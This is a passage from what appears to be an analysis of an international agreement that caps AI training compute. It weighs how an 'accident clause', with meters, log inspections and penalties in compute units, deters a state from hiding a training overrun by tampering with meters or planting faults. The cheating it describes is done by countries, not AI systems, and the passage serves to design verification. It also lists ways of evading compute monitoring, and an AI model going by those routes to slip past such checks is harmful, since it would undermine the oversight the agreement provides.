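A might prevent the collapse in the middle column by confessing on the first day, or B might prevent it by waiting, as Pakistan did after the Indian missile. But the agreement gives A no assurance that confessing will help and gives B no way to check A's account. Under the drafted clause, A loses about a week of training and 8 units from its next run.

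Suppose instead that A's officials ordered the operator to disconnect the two blocks from the meter. Without an accident clause, B sees what it saw before and responds in the same way, so A gains nothing by being honest in the first version. With the clause, investigators find this time that the update works properly on the spare meter, and they see in the logs that somebody changed the settings by hand. A's excuse fails, so it gives up 32 units instead of 8, and B may respond for 90 days.

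To cheat more cleverly, A could put a real fault in the update. The investigators would reproduce the fault and accept the excuse, but A would still have to delete the extra training and give up 8 units. A would end up worse off than if it had complied, and it could not blame the same fault again. The clause can therefore make this lie unprofitable even if nobody detects it.

That calculation fails if the last 8% of training gives A something worth far more than the computing it must give up. For example, A might use the model to find a much better training method before it reports the overrun, and no reduction in its next run would make up for that. For runs near the point where a little more training could bring such a gain, the countries would need equipment that stops the training at the limit, with a second meter from a different supplier in case the first one fails.
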